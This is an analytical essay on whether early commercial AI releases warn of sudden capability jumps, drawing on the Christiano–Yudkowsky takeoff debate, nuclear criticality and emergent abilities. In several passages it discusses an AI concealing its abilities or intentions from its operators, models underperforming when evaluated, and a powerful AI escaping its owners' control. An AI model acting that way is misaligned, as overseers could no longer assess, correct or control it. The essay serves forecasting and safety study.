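# Do early commercial AI releases give reliable warning of sudden capability jumps?

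## What the claim says and what counts as a warning

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and sell access to them, releasing a stronger version every few months. Many people who worry about where AI is heading find some reassurance in these releases. They reason that weaker systems would presumably come before one powerful enough to transform the economy or escape human control. Competition would push companies to release those weaker systems, and the public would see what was coming while it could still prepare.

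The expectation grew out of an older argument about how fast AI would advance. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts a 2008 debate on the question between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson expected AI to change the world as the Industrial Revolution did, through many inventions over decades. Yudkowsky expected AI to go from human-like to unimaginably smarter in anywhere from a few hours to a few years. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), argued for the gradualist side in 2018. He said that a slightly worse version of an invention usually comes first and is usually almost as useful.

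That argument is the technical half of the claim. The commercial half is that developers lose money by delaying a release. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy whom Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog in June, pointed out that a developer earns back much of a model's enormous training cost in the few months after release, before rivals catch up and margins shrink. A developer that holds back a weaker system to perfect it loses that income, and its customers go to a competitor with something similar. Together, the two halves lead to the bold conclusion that no transformative system can arrive without visible forerunners, because somebody would already have sold them. Even people who distrust the companies can believe this, because the warning is a by-product of seeking revenue and doesn't depend on good intentions.

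OpenAI has made a version of the claim into policy. The company used to picture artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, as a single moment of change, so it was cautious and at first withheld its early text generator GPT-2. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* now describes AGI as one point in a gradual series of increasingly useful systems. The company therefore favors what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing each system, learning from it, and using the lessons to make the next one safe.

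### The terms

A precursor is an earlier, weaker system that shares most of its technology with a later, much more capable one. The brick-sized mobile phone of the 1980s was a precursor of the slim handsets that followed. The carrier pigeon also delivered messages, but it was not a precursor, because studying pigeons could not have taught anyone about handsets.

A discontinuity, or jump, is progress far above what the past trend predicted. Katja Grace, who studies the history of technological progress, measures its size by how many years progress at the old rate would have needed to produce the same gain. If a child who normally grows six centimetres a year grows thirty in one summer, that is a five-year jump. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* quotes Grace's definition, including the awkward requirement that someone judge how to extend the old trend. A jump may shrink or vanish if that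 person extends the trend from the last two years instead of the last twenty.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last, with fast ones taking minutes, hours or days, moderate ones months or years, and slow ones decades or centuries. Christiano uses economic growth instead, and calls a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one year. World output now grows by just under 3 per cent a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even a slow takeoff by this definition would involve much faster growth than today's.

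Release lag is the time between a developer having a capability and the public being able to use it. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck Shlegeris puts OpenAI's lag with GPT-4 at about seven months, counting from the end of the model's main training run. During the lag, the system is an unreleased model, which the public cannot use even if its developer does. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* describes lags of months as normal for the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

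Evidence counts as a warning only if outsiders can see it, if it points to the coming capability, and if it arrives early enough to act on. Evidence that would look the same whether or not the capability was coming fails the second condition. Warning time is the interval between when outsiders could first recognise that a capability is coming and when that capability exists.

### Five steps from precursor to warning

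For a commercial release to warn anyone, five things have to happen:

1. A weaker version of the transformative system exists some time before it.
2. The weaker version's performance points to what is coming.
3. Someone releases it.
4. Observers read it correctly.
5. Enough time remains to act.

People who plan for floods and storms use a similar chain. *Early warning system*, a definition from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), lists four linked elements: knowledge of the risk, monitoring and forecasting, communication of the warning by an official source, and preparedness to respond. Failure in one can make the whole system fail, as when an accurate flood forecast never reaches the people at risk.

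An AI warning is just as fragile, since any of the five steps can fail while the other four hold. There may be no weaker version to release. Yudkowsky's comparison is the nuclear bomb, which was not preceded by a slightly worse one. Or a weaker version may exist but mislead people. Yudkowsky also imagines an AI that hides its abilities because it expects people to switch it off if they learn how capable it is. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cite experiments that found similar but milder behaviour, in which models did worse under evaluation than in other settings.

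Companies can also withhold a precursor that would be very informative to outsiders. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that both companies hold models far more powerful than the ones they sell. Even when a precursor is released, people may not draw the right conclusion from it. According to Shlegeris, the ChatGPT moment seems to have surprised everyone, including the people who had worked on the product and others who had already talked to similar chatbots. And a warning that everybody understands can still come too late. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement.

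The warning depends on all five steps holding, so it can be unlikely even if each step is likely. If, for illustration, each step had an 80 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, the chance of all five holding would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

That calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because several companies are racing and a warning from any one of them would be enough. Three fully independent chances would raise the probability to 1 − (1 − 0.33)³, or about 70 per cent, but the chances are not independent. If the technology has no useful intermediate version, no company can release one, and a government that needs three years to act will need them whichever company releases first. Competition mainly improves the odds at the release step, and it may leave less time to act after a warning because it speeds every company up.

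### Continuous, slow and public

People often conflate three questions when they argue about warning: whether progress is continuous, so that each advance lies close to the trend; whether it is slow, so that people have time to respond; and whether it is public, so that people outside the developer can follow it. Progress that has one of these properties may or may not have the others.

The term "slow takeoff" has added to the confusion. Christiano expected smooth progress and called it slow, which many readers took to mean that the takeoff would last a long time. Raemon argues in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* that a smooth takeoff may well be the faster kind. If AI becomes useful gradually, developers can use it to help build better AI throughout the takeoff, whereas in a sharp takeoff that help arrives only towards the end. Raemon prefers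 the terms "smooth" and "sharp".

A reader commenting on Raemon's post found any such pair of words too crude and preferred to estimate the time between a named start and end. The reader's start was "wakeup", when senior people in government grasp that AGI is coming, and the end was the first set of AI systems capable of taking over. This interval is close to warning time, but it starts when officials do know rather than when outsiders could have known, so it leaves out the time lost to inattention.

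Progress can be both continuous and fast, as it was with computer-generated faces. In 2014 a new technique, the generative adversarial network, produced crude black-and-white faces. By late 2018 later versions of the technique were producing faces that could nearly pass for photographs. Each project improved only a little on the one before, but someone who didn't follow the field during those four years would have missed all the steps in between.

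Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this sort of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep. The essay discusses researcher Tom Davidson's forecast that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems following within a year. On that forecast, a government that began work on a law at the 20 per cent mark and took four years to pass it would not finish until AI had passed through all these stages. *Continuity Assumptions* uses a pair of graphs to show that a steep continuous curve looks like a step from far enough away.

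The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, made much the same point against OpenAI in *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*. OpenAI treats continuity as grounds for trusting its trial-and-error approach, but it also expects AI to start changing the world within a few years, and by more than the last five centuries have. MIRI argues that being able to predict such an upheaval does not by itself make it safer.

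AlphaGo, the program that the London laboratory DeepMind built to beat the best human players of the board game Go, is an example of progress that was continuous but secret. A reader commenting at Astral Codex Ten was willing to believe that a graph of Go-playing strength inside DeepMind would have been continuous over the few years of the project. Everyone outside the team saw abrupt events. The reader was complaining about gradualism in general, because with hindsight one can nearly always find some measure, group and period that gives a straight line. Gradualists may still be right about how technology develops, but the complaint counts against using their view as a promise of warning, because a curve that only the developer could have drawn at the time could not have warned anyone else.

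Outsiders can also miss progress that nobody is hiding. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra sets out a fast-takeoff view in which AI automates AI research and becomes vastly superhuman within months, while batteries, materials and spacecraft improve little faster than before. The systems' mental abilities would rise quickly and smoothly, but people outside the companies, judging by the physical world around them, would notice very little until centuries' worth of technology arrived within months or even days.

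Jumps do not always come as a surprise. When a new bridge opens, an hour's detour can shrink to a minute in a single day. That is a discontinuity, but it surprises nobody in town because they have watched the bridge being built for three years. Continuity is therefore neither enough to give a warning nor strictly necessary for one.

### Why the answer matters

If the signs appear in public and in time, governments can wait for clear evidence before stepping in, and meanwhile watch the products and study systems that fall slightly short of human ability. Without such signs, according to Astral Codex Ten, the conventional wisdom will still be that transformative AI is thirty years away when it arrives, and people will have had to prepare their safety methods with no chance of trial and error.

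The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes policymakers as facing an "evidence dilemma". Measures based on thin evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared for a sudden jump in capabilities, or even make mitigation impossible. Companies and governments have tried to ease the dilemma with early-warning arrangements, some of which trigger specific precautions when new evidence of risk appears. These arrangements depend on the evidence they receive, so one that relies on released products would not trigger precautions if the jump occurred in a model that was never released.

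## Why a weaker version should come first, and the case against

Most of the case for expecting a weaker version first comes from one essay, Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Christiano considered whether AGI would come as a breakthrough within a small group or as a continuous acceleration across the economy or a large firm, and thought the second more likely. According to Astral Codex Ten, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. At about the same time, *Will AI see sudden progress?*, from Katja Grace's research group AI Impacts, collected the arguments for a sudden takeoff, but its author did not yet find any of them very compelling.

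In September 2021 Yudkowsky worked through the essay passage by passage in an online chat, and Christiano then joined to argue with him. The transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), is the best place to see what the expectation of a weaker version depends on, although the two are sometimes bad-tempered and often fail to address each other's points.

### Christiano's argument

The argument is about inventions in general:

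1. Many people are trying to build some valuable thing.
2. A slightly worse version of it is easier to build.
3. The slightly worse version is almost as valuable.
4. So someone builds the worse version first and profits from it.

Suppose many firms want to make a battery that will drive a car 1,000 kilometres. A 900-kilometre battery is easier to make and drivers will pay nearly as much for it, so a firm that waits until it can reach 1,000 will lose its customers to a firm that sells the 900-kilometre battery first.

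Christiano applied this to AI by claiming that a system slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would still transform the world. It would make the economy grow almost as fast and give its owner almost as much military power. Growth would therefore pass through something like 30 per cent a year on its way from 3 per cent to 3,000 per cent.

Christiano made the same point about funding. Suppose a company can raise $10 billion to train a system that could take over the world. He reasoned that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worth raising $5 billion for a system that could merely transform the world, because its owner would have had six months of enormous profits. A rival could also have spent less, sooner, to gain a large military advantage and used it to seize the larger project. By the same reasoning, the $5 billion system would have a $2.5 billion forerunner,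 and so on down to systems too weak to alarm anyone.

If the lesser systems are this valuable, their effects should show up in economic statistics. Christiano's test is therefore whether a four-year doubling of world output comes before the first one-year doubling. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Most of economic history fits this pattern. AI Impacts looked for times when output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long, and the most recent it found were thousands of years ago, in periods such as 10,000 to 4,000 BC.

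However, *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* shows a weakness in the test by dividing the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI part starts at 0.1 per cent of the economy and grows fivefold every year, while the rest grows by 3 per cent. If total output starts at 100, it reaches about 103, 108, 122 and 175 at the end of the first four years, and 428 at the end of the fifth. Output has more than doubled in one year after growing by only 75 per cent in the previous four, so this takeoff counts as fast, although AI grew at the same rate throughout. Someone who watched only total output would have seen annual growth of about 3, 5, 12 and 44 per cent before the year in which it more than doubled.

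### Most of the technology, little of the effect

Yudkowsky conceded that, whatever happens, people will be able to look back and find earlier systems that foreshadowed the final one. Even the first nuclear reactor had an almost-working version an hour before the working one. But he objected that Christiano went from the existence of a precursor to its importance without showing how the two were connected.

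Yudkowsky argued that an earlier AI could contain 19 of the 20 key insights behind a later one without having 95 per cent of the later system's intelligence, or even 10 per cent of its effect on the world. He asked where to find a company that had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas before Amazon and now has 10 per cent of Amazon's market value, or a cryptocurrency a year older than Bitcoin that had all but one of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

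These examples are weaker evidence than they look. Online shops and currencies attract users partly because they already have users, so a competitor with a slightly worse product can end up with almost nothing. Amazon's market value reflects its win over competitors and is little evidence of whether online shopping improved in a jump. Yudkowsky himself warned Christiano later in the conversation that a company's earnings can differ greatly from the value it produces.

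His example of concealment doesn't have this problem. In it, an AI wants to do something its operators would forbid. If it can hide only 95 per cent of what its actions mean, it expects to be caught and does nothing, but once it can hide everything, it acts. A small gain in ability completely changes its behaviour, because only total concealment is useful to it. The operators of the weaker system would have seen nothing unusual.

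Christiano replied that his claim was about what the earlier systems could do, and that he had no strong view about how much technology they would share with the later one. If some final prototype could improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, he expected that a system built years earlier could have done so in a month, so the earlier system would have taken off first. This answers the argument about 19 insights out of 20, but not the concealment case, in which the earlier system can do practically the same thing but has a good reason not to.

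### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample was the human species. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of human brain technology but far less than 10 per cent of the human effect on the world. No other primate can drive a car even at ten times the human accident rate, or build a spaceship that gets even a tenth of the way to the Moon.

Astral Codex Ten adds that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and roughly quadrupled again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase produced a somewhat cleverer animal, while the second led to mathematics and nuclear weapons. There were intermediate species, but they spanned only about seven million of the 500 million years since complex animals became common. The same fraction of AI's history since 1955 would be about one year. The comparison is very forced, as the essay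 says, but it shows how a real series of precursors could pass too quickly to be of much use as a warning.

Christiano answered that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, and the abilities that later made humans so powerful contributed little to that. Simple changes might have made chimpanzees far better at science or at passing on culture, but evolution wasn't selecting for those abilities. AI developers want useful systems, so they will make each easy improvement as soon as they see it. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department, then sets one up and sees sales leap from almost nothing to millions. A company that cared about profit would have set one up much sooner.

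Yudkowsky thought this explained away the evidence too quickly. Evolution selected early humans for chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, not for building nuclear plants, yet the resulting brain was general enough for nuclear physics. He argued that a fairly small addition to a chimpanzee-like design must therefore be able to produce a huge range of abilities at once. Because this is a claim about which designs exist, it would hold whatever the designer was aiming for.

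Both men have a point, and later discussion has mostly been about how to weigh their arguments. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls Christiano's reply the "changing selection pressures argument" and complains that such an influential argument has received very little scrutiny. It ends only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast takeoff. A comment on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* offers a more useful framing. The commenter says that simple, powerful changes to chimpanzees probably did exist, so the question is whether humans working on AI will miss changes of that kind. Developers are less likely to leave a large improvement unused because they can plan for gains several years off, whereas evolution selected only for changes that helped an animal's fitness straight away.

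This makes a sudden jump less likely but doesn't rule one out, because people can only pursue improvements that somebody has thought of. Luggage makers had a commercial incentive to improve suitcases, yet they took a remarkably long time to add wheels. The chimpanzee case therefore shows that a jump in general ability is possible, but it gives little idea of how likely one is in an industry that is looking for it. Astral Codex Ten reached a similar conclusion and gave the analogy little weight.

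### Whether anyone had been spending money

Christiano thought the jumps that do occur come in fields where people had invested little. He attributed DeepMind's advance in Go to a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had held the record, and even there he put the jump at only a few years' progress. Where many well-funded teams compete, they have already made the easy gains, so none gets far ahead by spending a bit more.

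He expected AI to become that sort of field. In 2021 he guessed that the world spent roughly $10 billion a year on AI research and development, and he thought the figure would reach something like trillions before AI became transformative. He said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if research spending went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year, since the new money could buy several years of progress at once.

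Yudkowsky doubted that total spending on AI mattered. He thought the world might spend a trillion dollars on AI while the decisive system came from "a weird prototype off to one side". In the Wright brothers' time, too, people were spending far more on other ways to travel. He borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a "secret", an important and knowable fact that few people know. Yudkowsky read Christiano as assuming that there are no secrets about how to build AGI. If such secrets existed, one group could put $1 billion into the right approach before anyone else had put in $100 million.

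*MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism* traces this dispute to a broader disagreement about how competent the world is. Christiano trusts profit-seeking investors to find the valuable approaches. Yudkowsky points out that the world didn't build vaccine factories before Covid-19, even though the benefits were enormous and fairly obvious. He allows that AGI might come from an area where everyone is already looking for profitable advances, but he doesn't want to assume it.

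Investment is good evidence against a sudden jump in the kind of system that many companies are already improving. If transformative AI is a stronger version of today's commercial models, one company will struggle to find a huge gain that all the others have missed. Investment is much weaker evidence against a jump from a new kind of AI that most of the industry is ignoring. But Yudkowsky's side also has to explain why a better approach would stay neglected when so many people had a reason to look for it.

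### When the first version arrives

Christiano's position rested on the view that people usually build the first version of a technology somewhat before it would be "a really really big deal." In his view, the first version is poor and becomes more important as people improve it each year. His example was OpenAI's early coding assistant Codex, which he considered almost useless at the time.

A powerful version can come first. A technology may need several ingredients, and if the last to arrive is an idea, the others may already be plentiful. A group that found a missing idea for AI could immediately run it on enormous data centres that companies had built for other models. Its first working version might already be powerful, and the weaker versions that would have given useful warning would have existed only in a few small experiments.

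Christiano expects self-improvement to follow the same pattern, with AI that is mediocre at improving AI arriving before AI that is great at it. He imagined a system that made AI research as a whole twice as fast, then another doubling perhaps six months later, and another three months after that. If the first doubling takes a year and each one takes half as long as the last, the total time is 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + …, which never exceeds 24 months. Half of that time is gone after the first doubling and three-quarters after the second. Even gradual self-improvement therefore leaves outsiders very little time to react unless they notice the mediocre stage.

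Yudkowsky objected that "before" might mean a month or an hour. A self-improving process can behave like a nuclear chain reaction, in which a tiny change in one quantity determines whether the reaction dies out or grows. This part of the dispute is still open. In the podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*, the host and guest debate whether human-level AI could lead to tens of billions of superintelligent systems within about a year. The host had long been sceptical, expecting shortages of computing power and of data from human experts to slow the process.

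### Prototypes and permission

So far the dispute has been about whether a valuable precursor exists. Yudkowsky also argued that a precursor could exist and have almost no economic effect. He expected the decisive system to be a research prototype, because prototypes run well ahead of anything a company can sell. The developer might be able to use the same technology for a true self-driving car, he said, and regulators would approve the car a few years after the world had ended. (Yudkowsky expects the first sufficiently powerful AI to kill everyone.)

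Regulation would hold back other precursors in the same way. An AI that designed a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would hardly speed up vaccination, since nearly all the delay comes after the design. Perfect machine translation would not change the laws that stop people from working in other countries. Yudkowsky therefore expected world output to stay close to its usual trend until the end, whatever AI could do in the laboratory.

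Christiano found this implausible for the world as a whole. He argued that AI could improve factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment, power lines and many data centre components, and that some governments would surely allow it. He added that adoption could have a large economic effect without involving many people. He estimated that Google alone was already about 1 per cent of the American economy, and in his scenario it and its peers would grow to 10 or 20 per cent.

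By the end of their discussion, Christiano no longer thought that Yudkowsky especially expected a hugely profitable model to come out of nowhere, although Yudkowsky did think a model that ended the world could. The two therefore agreed about much of what the next few years might look like, and struggled to find anything to bet on. Years of smooth commercial progress count in Christiano's favour because he predicted them, but they are limited evidence because Yudkowsky's view allows for them too.

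### Which premises survive

The premise that many people are trying is sound for AI in general but doubtful for any approach the industry has overlooked. The criticisms barely weaken the premise that a slightly worse version is easier to build. Yudkowsky mostly accepts it, but points out that it doesn't establish how much earlier the worse version will appear.

The weak point in this argument is the claim that the worse version is almost as valuable. That is reasonable for work where a few more mistakes only take a bit more time to fix, such as translating documents or writing routine software, but not where a task has to succeed completely or the law forbids the weaker product. Taking over the world looks more like a task that has to succeed completely, since a failed attempt would bring a fierce response. AI Impacts adds that even smooth progress might not be safe, because the world could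 be taken over without a step change in anything, although it considered that less likely.

Without that premise, it is much less certain that somebody will profit first. The funding argument, for example, holds only if half the money buys a large part of the ability, investors realise this, and the owner can put the lesser system to profitable use within six months. Yudkowsky added that the owner must also be able to control the system. He thought an AI strong enough to transform the world against the resistance of governments might already be strong enough to escape.

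He was willing to suppose that the argument succeeded anyway. Perhaps a company would sell a superhuman translator for six months and make a lot of money, and then everybody would die. This forerunner would satisfy Christiano's premises about value and profit but give people very little warning, because they couldn't tell from an excellent translator that its successor, half a year away, could overpower governments.

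### From what is built to what people can see

Even if every premise held, Christiano's conclusion would be about what people build and use, not what the public sees. His definition of a slow takeoff includes an acceleration inside a large firm, and a firm can profit from a system without selling access to it. When Yudkowsky asked what he meant by things getting crazy, Christiano's first example was Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research. In that scenario, the users of the valuable precursors would be Google's own staff.

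The argument for a public warning therefore also has to assume that whoever builds the weaker system soon lets outsiders use it or learn what it can do. Christiano touched on this only in an aside, when he expected the usefulness of coding assistants to rise smoothly, "with step sizes determined by arbitrary decisions about when to release something". If a laboratory's models improve a little every month but it releases only one a year, the public sees a year of progress at once. If it stops releasing models, the public sees no further progress, even while the models keep improving.

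Competition gives developers a reason to release, and the funding argument lends this some support, because customers are the most obvious source of those absurd profits. But developers can also have reasons to keep a system private. Yudkowsky described developers who kept quiet about an impressive but not decisive system because a demonstration would bring unwelcome attention. He also imagined a precursor that DeepMind used internally, on a dozen experiments, to help build smaller AIs. Its successor would then improve itself. In that scenario, the weaker version that Christiano predicts would exist, but nobody outside the company would have seen it.

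Some warning signs would be visible without a release. Christiano expected huge increases in chip manufacturing, wild bidding for scarce components and soaring valuations for AI companies. Yudkowsky replied that Tesla and Bitcoin had soared too, with little effect on housing or steel. A boom reflects investors' hopes and would look much the same if those hopes were mistaken, so it is poor evidence of any particular capability.

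Rapid economic growth would be a harder warning to dismiss. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10 per cent in some year before any catastrophe, and offered this as something to bet on, though he admitted that this warning "might be too late to be helpful".

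## How gradual improvement can produce an abrupt result

Christiano expected a slightly worse AI to be almost as useful as a slightly better one. The same assumption is badly wrong for some technologies. An aircraft with 90 per cent of the range it needs to cross the Atlantic cannot carry any passengers across. Range has a threshold, a level at which a gradual change in the quantity produces a sharp change in the practical result. Thresholds are a good reason to doubt that a weak system's performance shows what later systems will do, but people can predict some thresholds quite well by measuring the right quantity.

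### Chain reactions

In a nuclear reactor, neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons that can split other atoms. Physicists write k for the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. When k is below 1, each generation is smaller than the last and the reaction dies out, unless a source keeps adding neutrons. Uranium is itself a weak source, because a few of its atoms split on their own.

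One neutron from the source leads to k neutrons in the next generation, k² in the one after that, and so on. Counting the original neutron, the total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

In a nuclear reactor, k is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in the current one. If k is 0.9, each neutron from an outside source leads to a total of 10 neutrons, including itself. The total rises to 100 when k is 0.99 and to 1,000 when k is 0.999. *Effect Of Reactivity Changes On Subcritical Multiplication*, part of a US Department of Energy handbook on reactor theory, gives the example of a source that emits 1,000 neutrons a second. The reactor's neutron level is 2,500 a second when k is 0.6 and 71,400 a second when k is 0.986.

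Once k reaches 1, the total number of neutrons has no limit, and above 1 the reaction grows even without an outside source of neutrons. Yudkowsky's comparison of self-improving AI with a chain reaction rests on the "very huge gap in output behavior" between a k of 0.999 and one of 1.001. At 0.999, a single neutron leads to 1,000 neutrons in all, while at 1.001 it leads on average to about 22,000 in the ten-thousandth generation alone, and the number is still rising.

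The corresponding quantity for AI would be how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. If every gain in research ability led to another gain nine-tenths as large, the gains from one breakthrough would gradually shrink away, adding up to ten times the original benefit. But if each gain led to a slightly larger one, the gains would keep growing until something else ran short. A company might therefore see only modest benefits from using AI in its own research until shortly before the benefits became enormous.

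### How Fermi's team predicted the Chicago Pile

The physicist Enrico Fermi and his team built the first nuclear reactor in a squash court at the University of Chicago in the autumn of 1942. It was a pile of graphite bricks containing lumps of uranium. As the pile grew, a smaller share of the neutrons escaped through its surface, so k rose with each layer. The team wanted to predict which layer would bring k to 1.

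Every night Fermi's team left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. This reading, A, climbed faster and faster, so it was awkward to extrapolate. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) describes how they solved this by dividing the square of the pile's effective radius, R², by A. If the materials had been only just good enough to sustain a reaction in an infinitely large pile, A would have grown in proportion to R² and the ratio would have stayed the same. With better materials, the ratio would fall, reaching zero at the layer where the reaction could sustain itself.

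| Layers built | A (counts a minute) | R²/A |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 25 | 148 | 270 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |

The foil reading nearly tripled over the last three layers in the table, while the ratio kept falling as before. A straight line through the ratios at layers 15 and 25 reaches zero at about layer 48. A line through the ratios at layers 51 and 54 reaches zero at about layer 56, where Fermi put the critical point. Even the first line, a crude forecast from a pile less than half built, would have been only eight layers off, and safely too early rather than too late.

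Reactor operators still use the method. They plot the reciprocal of the multiplication, which equals 1 − k and falls to zero as the reactor approaches criticality. DOE's *Subcritical Multiplication* gives an example in which the count rate doubles, from 42 to 83 a second, as a reactor covers half the remaining distance to criticality. The same rule applies however close the reactor is, so each time the count rate doubles, operators know that the remaining distance has halved.

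Fermi's team put strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, into the pile well before it could go critical, and removed them once a day to check their progress. According to the Nuclear Museum, they knew by the night of December 1 that the fifty-seventh layer would be enough to make the pile critical. The next day they pulled out the last strip. The museum quotes the physicist Herbert Anderson, who remembered the clicks of the neutron counter speeding up until they merged into a roar. The team had predicted this dramatic change to within about a layer.

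The reaction was also fairly slow. With all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006 and the intensity doubled roughly every minute, because growth depended on the small share of neutrons that emerge some time after an atom splits. A bomb's reaction doesn't depend on these delayed neutrons, so it grows enormously faster. People can therefore know where a threshold lies without knowing how much time they will have after crossing it.

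The team's earlier, smaller experiments had been a less reliable guide. They had estimated k for each arrangement of uranium and graphite from test piles that were too small to go critical, and Fermi later concluded that these estimates were probably 0.003 or 0.004 too low. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, reports that the pile went critical at three-quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. The designers had deliberately allowed a generous margin, but part of the difference came from an error of less than half a per cent in k. Near a threshold, a small error in estimating the underlying quantity can greatly change the prediction of when the threshold will be crossed.

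Fermi's team knew from theory what to measure and which value mattered. They could take a reading after each small step and stop whenever they liked. AI developers have much less of this knowledge and control. Because Fermi's project was secret, only his own side got any warning from the readings.

### Long tasks

Suppose a job takes 100 steps, a mistake at any step ruins it, and mistakes happen independently. A system that gets each step right with probability p will finish the job with probability p¹⁰⁰. The table shows how the chance of finishing depends on the number of steps.

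| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Someone who tried only the 100-step job would see a system go from failing almost every time to succeeding reliably. They could also miss much of the early progress. If per-step reliability rose from 0.9 to 0.95, the system would make half as many mistakes but still finish only about 0.6 per cent of its attempts, so a hundred trials would more likely than not produce no success.

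Counting mistakes would give a much better picture, because it would show the error rate falling from one step in ten to one in a hundred, then one in a thousand. The tester could also measure how long a job the system completes half the time. That length grows about tenfold each time, from about 7 steps to 69, then 693. Like Fermi's ratio, these measures change well before the result that people care about.

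Real work doesn't fit the formula exactly. A system that checks its work may catch mistakes before they do harm. If it caught and fixed nine out of ten, a model with 0.99 reliability per step would perform as if it had 0.999, and its success rate on the 100-step job would rise from 37 to 90 per cent. A new checking routine could therefore cause a jump without anyone training a new model. Mistakes also tend to cluster, because a system that has misunderstood the job will get many steps wrong at once. The formula explains how a jump can happen, but it isn't a reliable way to predict when one will.

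### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that language models gained some abilities suddenly as they grew. They called these abilities emergent, meaning that smaller models lack them and larger ones have them. *Emergence* (2025) quotes their test, which requires random performance up to a certain scale and performance well above random after it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning, translation from a few examples and some coding tasks among such abilities. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) quotes Wei and colleagues' conclusion that researchers could not predict these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. If so, a released model that scores no better than guessing gives no indication of whether its successor will do the same.

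Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness might come from the scoring. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and many tests give credit only if the whole answer is exactly right. Suppose the answer to a sum has five digits and each digit is one token. A model that gets each digit right 50 per cent of the time gets the whole answer right about 3 per cent of the time. At 70 per cent per digit it scores about 17 per cent, and at 90 per cent it scores about 59 per cent. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that a smoother score, such as the probability the model gives to each correct token, can show steady improvement where exact-match scoring shows a leap.

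This is the same calculation as for long tasks, so the jump is still real. A bank transfer with four out of five digits correct is still wrong. But the gradual improvement greatly increases the chance of warning, because someone who could see the token probabilities might notice the ability developing before the jump.

Later work defended part of the original claim. Du and colleagues (2024) linked the sudden gains to a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) summarises their view that some of the breaks are real and occur when the loss falls below a certain level. That would give forecasters a quantity like k to watch, although each ability might have its own critical value.

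*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) gives a different explanation, based on hundreds of small models trained to add. The models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit ones. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting state and the order of its training examples. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that had not. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

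The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous score, so the scoring rule could not be the whole explanation. The models also did not all gain the ability at the same size. Successful runs first appeared rather abruptly among three-layer models, well before most runs succeeded.

They saw something similar in a real language model, Qwen2.5. They reset its final layers to random values 80 times and retrained each copy on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When a tenth of the training data came from MMLU, the scores of the smaller version's copies split into two groups, while copies of a version three times as large all scored around the guessing level or better. This is weaker evidence than the addition experiment, because much of the difference came from whether a copy had learned to answer in the required format, and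 the retraining did not restore the model's original ability.

Still, the result makes an earlier model's failure harder to interpret. Developers usually can't afford to train a very large model many times, so the public sees the result of only one training run at each size. If that model fails, another training run of the same design might have succeeded.

### Predicting large models from small ones

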